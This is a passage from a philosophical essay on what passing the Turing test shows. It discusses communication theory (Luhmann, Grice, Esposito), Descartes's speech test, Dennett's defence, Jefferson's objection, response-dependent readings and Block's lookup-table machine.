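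*Im Imitationsspiel* ("In the Imitation Game"), a later article by Dickel (2025), presents the test as a blueprint for solving the problem of machine intelligence through communication. According to a University of Mainz notice, the article's central thesis is that AI is mainly a communicative construction whose plausibility depends largely on the design of its interfaces. This goes further than the precondition argument. If intelligence is only something that people ascribe to one another and to machines in conversation, then being intelligent just means being accepted as intelligent, and a pass would be enough to show intelligence. Proudfoot similarly reads Turing as holding that a machine thinks if people respond to it as a thinking thing.

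This is a plausible account of how the label "AI" spreads, but an incomplete account of intelligence. A friendlier interface may persuade more people to call a program intelligent, but it won't help the program prove a theorem. If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a machine can have more or less of it than people think, and the precondition argument is right that intelligence is a separate question.

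### Whether communication requires an intention

*On the Ethics of Communication Between Humans and AI* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2022) denies outright that machines can communicate, so Gunkel was too quick to say that nobody disputes their ability to do so. The paper relies on Paul Grice's theory of meaning, in which a speaker intends to bring about something in the listener, such as a belief or an action, and also intends the listener to recognise that intention.

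Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld give the example of someone who can warn distant people of a forest fire only with smoke signals. The people see clouds of smoke with odd gaps, guess that somebody is making them on purpose, and work out that they are a warning. The two sides have not agreed on a code, so the signal can succeed only because the observers recognise an intention. Similarly, a sign that prohibits bathing loses its force when people know that the authority that put it up no longer exists, although the words are the same. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that a chatbot has algorithms and not intentions, so its output only appears to consist of communicative acts.

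On this view, the man who waved away the fly did not say goodbye to anyone, and the onlooker was mistaken. Ordinary speech supports Grice, because an onlooker who found out about the fly would probably say "I thought you were waving at me", and not that the two of them had communicated. Dickel has an example more favourable to Luhmann. One person cries out, another takes the cry as a remark addressed to them, and the first explains that she has only stubbed her foot. By then the two are communicating, although she did not mean to tell the other person anything by crying out. A follower of Grice can reply that the communication started with her explanation, which she did intend. But the example shows that people often settle what someone meant, or whether they meant anything, by talking about it. They can ask a chatbot the same questions, and it will answer.

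The first premise is compatible with both Grice's and Luhmann's accounts of communication. It gives only a necessary condition, which Grice's listeners have to meet too. The people watching the smoke could not have recognised a warning unless they could treat the smoke as coming from someone who could have signalled something else. Grice's followers deny that meeting this condition is enough. If they are right, a machine may pass the Turing test, meet the condition, and still not be communicating. They can therefore accept the cautious conclusion that a pass shows that a machine has met a condition of communication, but they have to reject Esposito's stronger claim that machines have learned to take part in communication.

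Someone who wants to defend the stronger claim without giving up Grice could look for the intention outside the machine. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld allow that a sign can be linked to an intention indirectly, as the bathing sign is. When a bank's chatbot tells a customer that the branch closes at five, the bank presumably intends the customer to know this, and the chatbot works much like a sign. This covers scripted answers fairly well but doesn't help much with an open conversation, in which neither the developers nor the people who wrote the training text foresaw a particular sentence. For the same reason, Esposito thinks it makes no sense to trace an algorithm's answers back to the people who entered the data.

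Another reply is that a chatbot might have intentions of its own. In one conversation from April 2017, Cleverbot first denied being real, then claimed to be human, and later said it owned a Tiguan (a Volkswagen) called Akira. Another program ignored questions about boredom and brought up last night's television. Today's chatbots rarely make such mistakes, so these conversations, reproduced by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, can't rule out that current systems have intentions. But their main argument doesn't depend on the mistakes. They think that whatever runs on an algorithm has no mental states and so cannot intend anything. This is close to assuming what they need to prove, since someone who thinks that machines could have minds will also think that an algorithm could give rise to intentions.

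### Partners whom everyone knows to be machines

A more damaging objection is that the Turing test is too demanding a test of this precondition. A machine can be a good conversation partner for people who know it is a machine. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found this with ELIZA, his 1966 program, which picked out key words in what people typed and used a script to build replies from them. As Gunkel recounts, people who knew they were typing to a machine soon forgot it, much as theatregoers forget that the action on stage isn't real. Many asked to be left alone with the program and insisted it understood them, even after Weizenbaum had explained that it did not.

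The Chinese chatbot Xiaoice provided a far larger example in 2015. According to Esposito, it became the sixth most active celebrity on the social network Weibo within weeks, and had tens of billions of conversations, mostly about private matters. People generally didn't care whether they were chatting with a machine. Since they weren't trying to tell a machine from a person, this hardly qualifies as a Turing test, although Esposito notes that some consider it the largest in history.

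Esposito writes that what matters is whether an interaction has the features of communication with a contingent, autonomous partner, not whether people know they are dealing with a machine. This is hard to reconcile with her later statement that the Turing test measures a machine's ability to be such a partner. A chatbot that began every reply by admitting that it was a machine would fail every Turing test because it wouldn't pass for human, even if it answered questions superbly, noticed misunderstandings and surprised its users with things they hadn't known. Pantsar complains that deception has little to do with intelligence, and one could say the same of communication.

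The second premise therefore needs to be weaker. Perhaps a machine that passes has shown that people can treat it as a partner, although many machines that fail could have shown this another way. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, because the conclusion is only about machines that pass.

Even the weaker version depends on what treating something as a partner involves. If it is enough that someone can imagine the replies to be responsive, a doll meets the condition, and nobody needs an interrogator to establish it. The condition is more interesting if the replies must actually depend on what the other person has said, but then an interrogator could be wrong about whether it is met. For example, an interrogator might mistake a program that ignores every question and complains about its day for a rude human who chose not to answer. The program is unlikely to keep fooling interrogators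 over many games, because they will soon compare notes or grow suspicious of rudeness, but it could pass a short test with few interrogators.

The disguise is useful because people who know that they are talking to a machine often make allowances for it, as a child does for a doll and as ELIZA's users seem to have done. This makes it hard to tell how much of the conversation comes from the machine and how much from their goodwill. Interrogators who suspect a trick make fewer allowances and can ask follow-up questions that only a responsive partner could answer. If a machine still passes, its replies probably respond to what they say. But one could get the same result without the disguise by telling people that their partner is a machine and asking them to try to catch it ignoring what they say.

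### One self-referring partner or two

Höntsch, in *Die technische Kontingenz der Kommunikation* ("The Technical Contingency of Communication"), criticizes Esposito's use of Luhmann on Luhmann's own terms. Luhmann accepted that a misread gesture could count as communication, but only as a marginal case. He presupposed double contingency between two "self-referential" systems. Roughly speaking, a self-referential system produces each new operation from its own earlier ones and distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as a mind does when one thought leads to another. Esposito concluded from the marginal case that one self-referential partner is enough. Höntsch thinks that this is no longer communication in Luhmann's sense, but another way of processing information that can replace communication. The sociologist Armin Nassehi has described his car's navigation system as one of a growing number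 of machines with which people enter into double contingency. Höntsch calls this imprecise at best, since the driver has expectations about the device but it has none about the driver.

Part of Höntsch's case concerns the "address" of a communication, his term for whoever it comes from. Readers of a book can attribute it to its author, so they know whom to contradict or ask for more. When a computer assembles information from countless people's data, users cannot tell whose utterance it is. Höntsch thinks communication can then no longer continue, because people don't know whom to respond to. He adds that a computer can affect only the information in a communication and can neither utter nor understand anything.

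Luhmann himself was unsure whether using a computer counts as communication. In a lecture that Höntsch quotes, he imagines someone at a screen who calls up items from an information system and recombines them, with no sentence following on from another. He asks who is communicating with whom and whether his concept of communication still fits such a case or needs replacing, and says he has no answer at all. Esposito quotes another passage in which he leaves open whether work or play with computers is communication, and in particular whether double contingency is present on both sides. She too ends her 2017 paper without deciding whether algorithms really communicate or whether sociologists should describe what they do in some other way.

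Some of these doubts apply less to chatbots than to the systems Luhmann had in mind. In a chat, one sentence does follow on from another. The chatbot is also an address of a kind, since people attribute answers to ChatGPT by name, ask it to explain what it meant and complain when it gets something wrong, and the exchange continues. They cannot hold it responsible as they could an author, so Höntsch's worry doesn't disappear, but his claim that communication breaks off for lack of an address seems too strong for chatbots.

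The point about self-reference is harder to answer, and Esposito concedes much of it. She says of robotic toys that two cases of simple contingency don't add up to double contingency, and she still calls double contingency with learning algorithms "virtual". A program that rereads its own earlier replies before writing the next one refers to itself in a thin sense, but Luhmann meant more than that. However, he also counted conversations and organisations as self-referential systems, and these don't think as people do. So even if real double contingency requires self-reference on both sides, it may not require thinking on both sides.

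The objection forces a choice between two readings of the precondition. If both partners must have expectations about each other, a machine without any cannot meet the precondition, and the third premise is in doubt. The second premise also fails, because an interrogator sees only text and cannot check whether the witness expects anything. If a person only has to be able to treat the machine as a partner, both premises are more plausible. The argument works only on this one-sided reading, so its conclusion is modest. A pass shows something about how people can deal with the machine, but little about whether it treats them as partners.

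### Whether an unthinking partner could pass

The sociologists don't discuss a gap in the argument. Their examples of partners that don't think are a card index, robotic toys and a search engine. These show that someone can treat a thing as responsive although it has no thoughts, which supports the claim that a machine can meet the precondition without thinking. But all of them would fail a Turing test within a minute, so they don't show that a machine can pass without thinking. Similarly, standing is a precondition of dancing, and one can stand without being able to dance, but it doesn't follow that winning a ballroom competition shows only that the winner can stand. The test may check a modest condition by a method so demanding that nothing without intelligence could pass.

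To close this gap, Esposito needs evidence about machines that actually hold conversations. Her evidence is mostly about how they work. Translation programs improved once programmers stopped teaching them grammar and had them find regularities in huge collections of multilingual text. These programs now translate from Chinese, although neither they nor their programmers know the language. She thinks the same is true of ChatGPT, which finds patterns in text and produces sentences that its users understand but it does not. Esposito says that such machines succeeded because their programmers stopped trying to make them intelligent. Following the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, she compares this to how people learned to fly when they stopped building machines that flapped their wings like birds.

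Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so if machines resemble aeroplanes, Esposito's comparison suggests that they think in a way unlike ours, rather than that they don't think. She also emphasises that millennia of reflection have produced no agreed definition of intelligence, and then says that machines have not acquired it, whatever it is. It is difficult to see how she could know this. Her evidence does establish that the machines work differently from people, which is why she calls them neither smart nor stupid but different. That is a good reason not to infer humanlike thought from humanlike conversation, but it doesn't justify denying that machines think in some other way.

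Her treatment of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, has a similar weakness. Observers said that no human would have played its thirty-seventh move in one of the games, and professional players changed their strategies after studying it. Lee won the fourth game with an equally unlikely move of his own. Esposito concludes that people can learn from a machine that has no mind, and that no algorithm can produce possibilities that are not already implicit in its data. But "implicit" can be read very broadly. AlphaGo had refined its play over millions of games against itself, and in one sense every possible move, including Lee's, is implicit in the rules of Go.

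None of this refutes the third premise. There may be machines that can keep up a conversation under hostile questioning without thinking. But we can't use Luhmann's theory to determine whether there are, because it is about what has to happen for communication to take place, not what a machine would need to keep giving sensible answers to any question.

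## The argument that open-ended conversation requires intelligence

René Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine would need reason to keep giving sensible answers to any question. In the *Discourse on the Method*, he imagined a machine that could speak, and even cry out that it was hurt when somebody touched it. But he thought it could never rearrange its words to respond to the meaning of whatever people said to it, "as even the most stupid men can do". He concluded that people could always use conversation to tell a machine from a human being.

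Descartes believed that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works in any situation. One mechanism can produce a cry when someone presses the right spot, but there is no end to what people can say, and nobody could build a separate mechanism for every remark. It is hard to see how even ten thousand gears could produce a sensible conversation, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the clockwork automata of the day influenced Descartes's view of what machines could do.

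This argument consists of two claims: unrestricted conversation requires a general ability to reason, and no machine could have that ability. Turing rejected the second. He explained in 1950 that a digital computer is a "universal" machine because, with enough storage and a suitable program, it can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states. It doesn't need new parts for each new task, so Descartes's reason for ruling out a talking machine doesn't apply to it. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2025) writes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that large language models do not fail Descartes's test of speech.

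Only the first claim matters for the Turing test. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) describes Turing's game as a crystallisation of Descartes's observation that flexible speech is the mark of a human being. Turing may well have had Descartes in mind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites archival evidence that he knew of Descartes's test when he wrote his article.

### Questions about anything

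Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Shieber considers this open-endedness crucial, because it lets any area of human experience affect the verdict. If interrogators could ask only about chess, a chess program with a few stock phrases might pass.

An interrogator who can ask about anything may still get an uninformative answer. In Turing's first sample question, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. The reply sounds human, but the interrogator learns almost nothing from it about the witness's abilities. In March 2023, Rapaport made the same request of Google's chatbot Bard, which produced fourteen lines that didn't rhyme or keep to a sonnet's metre. Rapaport thought Turing's imaginary witness had been more honest.

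A witness who avoided every question would soon arouse suspicion, but a bundle of specialised programs might not. Turing's other sample questions are a sum and a chess problem, which a calculator and a chess program could handle separately. Such a bundle would closely resemble the machine Descartes imagined, with one mechanism for each task. To expose it, an interrogator would have to ask questions that combine several fields or depend on the witness's earlier answers.

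### The examination on a sonnet

Turing's best example of this kind of questioning is an imaginary oral exam. He pointed out that examiners already used a version of his game, without the second witness, to find out whether a student really understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". The witness in this exam has written a sonnet that begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day".

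The interrogator first asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. To see this, the witness has to notice that the new line is a syllable short and know that this matters in a sonnet. The witness also has to choose a relevant objection, since spring and summer differ in many other ways.

Next, the interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness agrees but objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Unlike the earlier objection about metre, this one requires knowing that the poet means the comparison as a compliment and that people associate winter with cold and gloom.

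The third question seems to change the subject. The interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness says, "In a way." Mr Pickwick is the genial hero of a Dickens novel with a well-known Christmas scene. To give this answer, the witness has to know the book and judge how strong the association is.

The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day and suggests that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the interrogator is serious, and explains that "a winter's day" means a typical one rather than a special one like Christmas. To answer this way, the witness has to see that the interrogator has combined two earlier answers into an apparent counterexample, work out why it fails, and recognise that the interrogator is teasing.

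None of these questions is difficult for an educated person, but each depends on the witness's previous answer. A student who had memorised an essay on the sonnet would struggle by the second question. The conversation also combines abilities that the earlier samples tested separately. Metre, manners, Dickens and logic all come up within a few lines, and the witness has to work out which matters at each point. It is hard to see how anyone could communicate well enough to hold this conversation without also being able to reason.

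Rapaport doubts that a machine's explanations of its own choices are genuine. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the real explanation and not just more plausible text, and Fortnow admitted that his reasoning was somewhat circular. Rapaport compares such answers to those of split-brain patients, who have had surgery to cut the connection between the two halves of the brain and sometimes invent reasons for their odd behaviour. He adds that everyone's explanations of their own behaviour may be like this.

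This is a good reason not to trust a machine's account of how it works, but it barely weakens Turing's example. "It wouldn't scan" is true of the altered line regardless of who wrote the original or why. The witness has to know something about metre to say so, even if metre played no part in how the witness wrote the sonnet. The examination tests whether the witness understands the poem, which doesn't require knowing how it wrote the poem.

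A more serious problem is that Turing's dialogue is now famous. A language model's training text probably includes it many times, along with a great deal of commentary on Shakespeare, so the model could repeat the right answers without understanding them. An interrogator today would need a different poem and different trick questions.

### Dennett's defence

Dennett made the general case for the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985). He said Turing assumed that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to perform "indefinitely many other clearly intelligent actions". In his view, the winner might not appreciate ballet, understand quantum physics or have a good plan for world peace, but everyone would see that it could think. He concluded that it would think "in every theoretically interesting sense".

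The argument is that the Turing test works like an ordinary exam. A teacher who asks six questions about a year's work learns something about how the students would answer hundreds of others, if they couldn't predict which six she would ask. A short conversation can likewise test a vast range of abilities without covering each one. The machine's designers don't know what the interrogator will ask, so the only reliable way to prepare the machine is to give it abilities that cover more or less everything.

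Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how much knowledge it can take to understand a single sentence. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers take "they" to mean the group, but if "advocated" becomes "feared", readers take it to mean the committee. The grammar is the same, so readers must be relying on what they know about committees, permits and people who hold parades. An interrogator can test this knowledge without asking about it directly.

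Language models now handle sentence pairs like this easily, which shows that a single probe can prove little. A machine has an even chance of guessing what "they" refers to, and might also use how often certain words occur together. Dennett's argument depends on the machine handling an unlimited supply of new probes. The argument is strongest when applied to machines that someone could build, since philosophers have imagined one that could pass the test by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation.

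The argument also fails if the designers can predict the questions. Rapaport cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's warning that GPT-4's training text may have included some of the exam questions later used to test it. He replies that students practise on old papers too, and recalls that when the SAT, an American college entrance exam, reused one at his high school, almost everyone in the class got a perfect score. As he says, a better test is whether the students or the machine can apply what they know.

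Dennett warned against restricted versions of the test in the same essay that defends the unrestricted one. One of his examples was CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State. It could work out things that nobody had told it directly, such as whether Vance's wife had met the wife of the Israeli prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no. People who asked only the questions one would naturally put to a diplomat could easily have overestimated it. Dennett thought that overestimating machines' comprehension was "a real social problem".

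Dennett's conclusion doesn't apply to every machine that has fooled someone. In his 2023 memoir, he distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and only the second gives his argument much force. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise says that the machine must pass as human over many trials, with questioners who know that one of the witnesses is a machine. The Encyclopedia counts success as at least defeasible evidence of intelligence.

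Some people object that a thinking thing must also perceive the world or have beliefs and desires, which a typed conversation can't check directly. Dennett answered that the test checks for these indirectly, because if they are necessary for thought, nothing without them will pass. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wanted a "total" Turing test that also covers what people do with objects, because he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about things it had never encountered. Language models trained on text have made this much easier to imagine. Either thinking doesn't require direct contact with objects, or a machine can converse without something that thinking requires. Dennett could accept the first conclusion, but the second would be a counterexample to his argument.

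### The polite convention

No conversation would have satisfied the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, he said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He thought that no machine could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, although it would be easy to build one that signalled such feelings.

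Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, Jefferson's objection meant that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. If two people held it, each would believe that he could think and the other could not. Turing said that people usually avoid arguing about this forever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to abandon the objection rather than become solipsists.

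Philosophers call this a parity argument because it requires the same standard of evidence for people and machines. We don't observe other people's thoughts, so we credit them with thought because of what they say and do. By this argument, if a machine converses just as well, we should credit it with thought too.

But one can reject solipsism without accepting Turing's test. I know that I think, and other people have brains like mine, grew up much as I did and behave as I do when I am thinking, so it would be very strange if I were the only one with thoughts. This reasoning doesn't extend to a computer, which shares only the behaviour. The New Atlantis suggests that people automatically assume anyone who looks human thinks, and look for coherent replies only after that. Turing's game deliberately hides appearance, so the interrogator has only part of the evidence people normally use.

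Biology probably can't be a requirement, though. Rapaport imagines visitors from another planet whose conversations with us are exactly like the ones we have with language models. He thinks we would have to give the same answer about whether the visitors are intelligent as we give for the models. He quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a Martian who learned a human language would deserve as much credit for knowing it as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Dummett said the same of a robot that behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language.

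If a Martian talks sensibly about grief, the most likely explanation is that it has some understanding of grief. A language model, though, may just be reproducing what people have written about grief, so the same words can be weaker evidence of understanding when they come from the model. Similarly, shared biology makes us confident that other people's words have the same sort of causes as our own.

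An interrogator can partly make up for this by asking the model to do something that nobody has written about. If the model solves an unfamiliar problem, it has shown some ability to solve problems, however it learned its vocabulary. Its answers can't show in the same way that it feels anything, because people have written about every feeling. Jefferson's demand is therefore much harder to meet for emotions than for intelligence. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question. That is reasonable if the question is about intelligence, but not if it is about whether a machine can suffer.

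A low-level description of how something works isn't enough to show whether it is intelligent, even if the description is true. Some people try to avoid the comparison with humans by saying that all a language model does is predict the next word. Rapaport answers that one could equally say that all he does when he writes an essay is fire neurons.

Turing had made a related point in October 1949 at a Manchester seminar, whose notes survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, argued that people can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could discover the program in even a fairly simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Our ignorance of how a brain works is not evidence that it works in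 a way no machine could.

The word "convention" is a weak point in Turing's reply. People can follow a convention without believing anything, as when guests praise a bad dinner. If we credit each other with thought only out of politeness, we could do the same for machines, but we would learn nothing about them. If we do it because of evidence, we have to compare the evidence for people with the evidence for machines, and good conversation is only part of that evidence.

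### Intelligence in the eye of the observer

The arguments so far all assume that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Diane Proudfoot reads Turing as rejecting this assumption. She compares intelligence to colour. According to one theory, being red is roughly a matter of looking red to normal people in normal light. She thinks Turing treated intelligence similarly, so that a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. Philosophers call such a concept "response-dependent".

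Proudfoot adds that the machine has to do this in the actual world, so a machine that is only imagined is not a counterexample. The rules of the game play the same role as normal light, by hiding the machine's body and making the interrogator compare the machine with a real person. If interrogators tend to see minds everywhere, that should help the machine and the person about equally over enough games. A user who confided in an early chatbot wasn't judging under these conditions, so Proudfoot doesn't have to call the chatbot intelligent.

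On the philosopher Shlomo Danziger's reading, whether machines can think depends on how society regards them. He thinks that in 1950 most people regarded a "thinking machine" as a contradiction in terms, whatever the machine could do. Fooling a single interrogator for a few minutes could not change this, and the interrogator might change his mind on learning which witness was the machine. The game therefore tests only whether engineers have built something that behaves like an intelligent being. If enough machines succeeded, people might eventually come to see machines as capable of thought, and only then would it be true that some of them think.

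Proudfoot objects that Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, and that he described his game as a criterion for thinking. This is fairly strong evidence against Danziger's interpretation of Turing. Danziger also accepts an odd consequence of his view, that if half of society regarded a machine as intelligent and half did not, there would be no neutral standpoint from which to say who was right.

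### Whether "think" has changed its meaning

Danziger's reading relies on a forecast that Turing made alongside his better-known one about the 70 per cent. Turing expected that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the way people use words would both have shifted enough for someone to talk about thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". Some experts were already talking this way before then. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1995 that computers had been thinking for 35 years.

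Rapaport (2025) treats the forecast as two predictions, one about words and one about opinion. He divides judges of language models into the "credulous", mostly ordinary users who take the output at face value and treat the model as intelligent, and the "incredulous", mostly experts who look for particular features of intelligence and find some missing. A model can pass with the first group and fail with the second, so Rapaport thinks it makes little sense to ask whether it has passed "the" Turing test. He recommends the weaker principle that judges who take a machine to have passed are willing to treat it as intelligent.

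A year later, Rapaport (2026) concluded in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the use of words had changed but that educated opinion was at best divided. He listed eighteen things a skeptical judge might look for, including whether a machine can carry out its own plans, remembers what it has been told, and cares about truth. He expected parts of the list to date quickly, and they have. For example, he wrote that there was no evidence of models making plans for themselves to carry out, but current models plan and complete long software tasks.

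His evidence about the public is informal. He points out that people ask chatbots for advice, accept the AI summary at the top of a Google search and even treat chatbots as companions. This tells us more about what people do than about what they mean by "think". He also cites the mathematician Martin Davis, who noticed that nobody hesitates to call a phone "smart". But hardly anyone believes that a phone is clever, so people can start using a word for machines without changing their opinion of them. Turing was right that a poll can't tell us whether machines think, but it would be a good way to check his forecast about how people talk.

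### Vindicating the test or changing the subject

If Proudfoot is right about intelligence, and not only about Turing, passing the test guarantees intelligence, because appearing intelligent under the right conditions is enough for being intelligent. On Danziger's view, passing does not guarantee intelligence, though it may help to bring about a society in which machines count as intelligent. Rapaport's weaker principle is the easiest of the three to accept, but it concerns only the judges' willingness to call a machine intelligent and leaves open whether they are right to do so.

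*Turing's Brainchild*, an introduction to Turing's article, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns unreliable judgements into indisputable results by making it obvious whether the ball went through. But the net doesn't explain why that should be worth two points. Similarly, people who doubt the Turing test usually question why passing should count as thinking, even if they agree that a machine passed.

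Rapaport compares the Turing test to a televised cooking contest. The winner is whoever the judges prefer, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that others would love. He thinks intelligence, like good cooking, has no independent standard, although he allows that a dish must at least be edible. That exception is important because a dish that made everyone ill would be bad even if the judges had loved it, and the illness would not depend on their taste.

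If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, it has a requirement of this kind too. Suppose a machine impressed every interrogator and then failed at every unfamiliar problem people gave it. Most of us would say the interrogators had been wrong, but we wouldn't say this about normal people who saw something as red in normal light. An account of intelligence on which the interrogators couldn't have been wrong is about how the machine strikes people rather than what it can do.

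Proudfoot could reply that such a machine would always fail in an unrestricted game, because interrogators would give it unfamiliar problems. She may well be right. But this is Dennett's claim that nothing can keep up an open-ended conversation without a wide range of other abilities, and its truth doesn't depend on how people respond to machines.

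## The machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could keep up an open-ended conversation without any intelligence, only by looking up replies that people wrote in advance. Nobody could build it, so it doesn't refute Dennett's argument, which is about machines that someone could build. But Block thought that if such a machine is possible in principle, good conversation can't guarantee intelligence.

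### Conversational intelligence

Block wanted to refute behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is just a matter of behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. He defended the opposing view, "psychologism", that intelligence also depends on how the behaviour is produced. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

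Before attacking behaviourism, Block tried to give it the best possible definition of intelligence. He rejected "whatever passes the Turing test" because it makes intelligence depend on who the interrogators are. Gullible ones might accept a program like ELIZA, and sharp ones might reject an intelligent machine because of its machine-like style. He instead defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, supposing for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without mentioning thought. He required a capacity, not a tendency, because someone who is paralysed or feigning stupidity can be intelligent without showing it.

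On the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The machine must have an answer to everything an interrogator could have said, not just to what the interrogator did say. Block added that this capacity is accurately called "conversational intelligence", because it covers only words. He didn't think this restriction affected his argument. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many sights and sounds in a given time, programmers could in principle store a movement for every sequence of them, just as they could store a reply to every remark.

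### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so fast, and a keyboard has only so many keys, so the number of things an interrogator could type in that time is finite. The programmers list every possible opening remark, including nonsense and typing errors, and write one sensible reply to each. Below each reply they list everything the interrogator could type next, and write one reply to each that takes account of the conversation so far. They continue until the hour runs out. The result is a tree in which every path from top to bottom is a complete conversation.

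The programmers can keep the replies consistent by imagining what one particular person would say. When Block restated the argument in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), he chose his Aunt Bubbles, whose strange nephew has sat her down at a teletype. If the interrogator types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." If the interrogator then types a row of x's and y's, she might say that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

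During the test, the machine finds the interrogator's first remark in the tree and prints the reply below it. When the next remark arrives, it follows the matching branch. It only compares characters, so it never has to work out what a remark means. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out that the programmers must also store the timing of each reply. A machine imitating someone's aunt would reveal itself if it divided 40803 by 203 as quickly as it said hello.

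The machine can give a sensible reply to anything, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". One can set out his argument as follows:

1. If the capacity for sensible conversation guarantees intelligence, nothing could possibly have the capacity and lack intelligence.
2. The lookup machine is possible, in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
3. The lookup machine has the capacity.
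4. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore, the capacity for sensible conversation does not guarantee intelligence.

Block supports the fourth premise with a story about a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Playing black against one and white against the other, he copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. He got even the trick from a comic book, so his moves aren't evidence of his own ability. The lookup machine's clever remarks are echoes too, but Block thinks the more basic problem is that the machine only matches and prints. If the same machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would have nobody to echo but would be just as unintelligent.

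He admits he can't say exactly what else intelligence requires, though he suspects it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He doesn't think he needs to say more. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better one.

Others had imagined such a machine before Block. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research, objected to Turing's test in the preface to the collection *Automata Studies*. They described a machine that looks up its response to the current and past inputs in a "dictionary". They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not our usual idea of it. *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim* (Łupkowski, 2024) quotes the passage. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a planet-sized gramophone with a hundred trillion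 recorded answers. Block worked out the details and answered the objections.

### Three claims about sensible conversation

People who say that sensible conversation shows intelligence could mean several things. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, separates three claims, which he calls the occasional, capacity and compact conceptions of intelligence:

- Occasional: anything that produces a sensible conversation is intelligent.
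- Capacity: anything with a general capacity for sensible conversation is intelligent.
- Compact: anything with that capacity is intelligent, as long as it doesn't need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Storage grows exponentially if each further exchange multiplies the amount needed, instead of just adding to it.

The occasional claim is false even without Block's machine, because a device that presses keys at random could, by astronomical luck, type an hour of sensible replies. As far as Shieber knows, nobody has defended this claim. The random typist doesn't refute the capacity claim, because it has no general capacity to reply sensibly, but the lookup machine does if Block's premises are true. Neither machine refutes the compact claim, because the typist lacks that capacity and the lookup machine needs exponential storage.

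Dennett suggested a condition of this kind when he responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. Block replied that accepting the condition means giving up behaviourism, because it concerns what goes on inside the machine. He also thought the condition was unclear. A big enough lookup machine might meet it if the machine only has to put off the exponential growth for long enough to be practical, but even human brains might fail to meet it if exponential growth has to be avoided altogether.

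Block needed a different example to refute the compact claim, so he imagined a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation needn't require exponentially more resources. Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, but it is much harder to be sure of that than with the lookup machine, because the computer's calculations would track everything your brain does. Block told Shieber in 2002 that this part of his article had gone too far.

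### The size of the table

Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, far fewer than in a real conversation. There are 1,000 possible conversations after one exchange, a million after two, and 1,000^50, or 10^150, after 50. The machine's remarks don't add to the number, because it has only one reply at each point in a conversation. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^70 conversations. Lem's hundred trillion recordings would be enough for four exchanges but not five.

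Block's own estimate was larger. He assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible strings. He pointed out that a tree needs much less space than a list of whole conversations, because conversations that begin the same way can share a branch. If the machine types half of the 100 sentences and has only one option each time, the figure drops to 10^750, which is still far too many to store.

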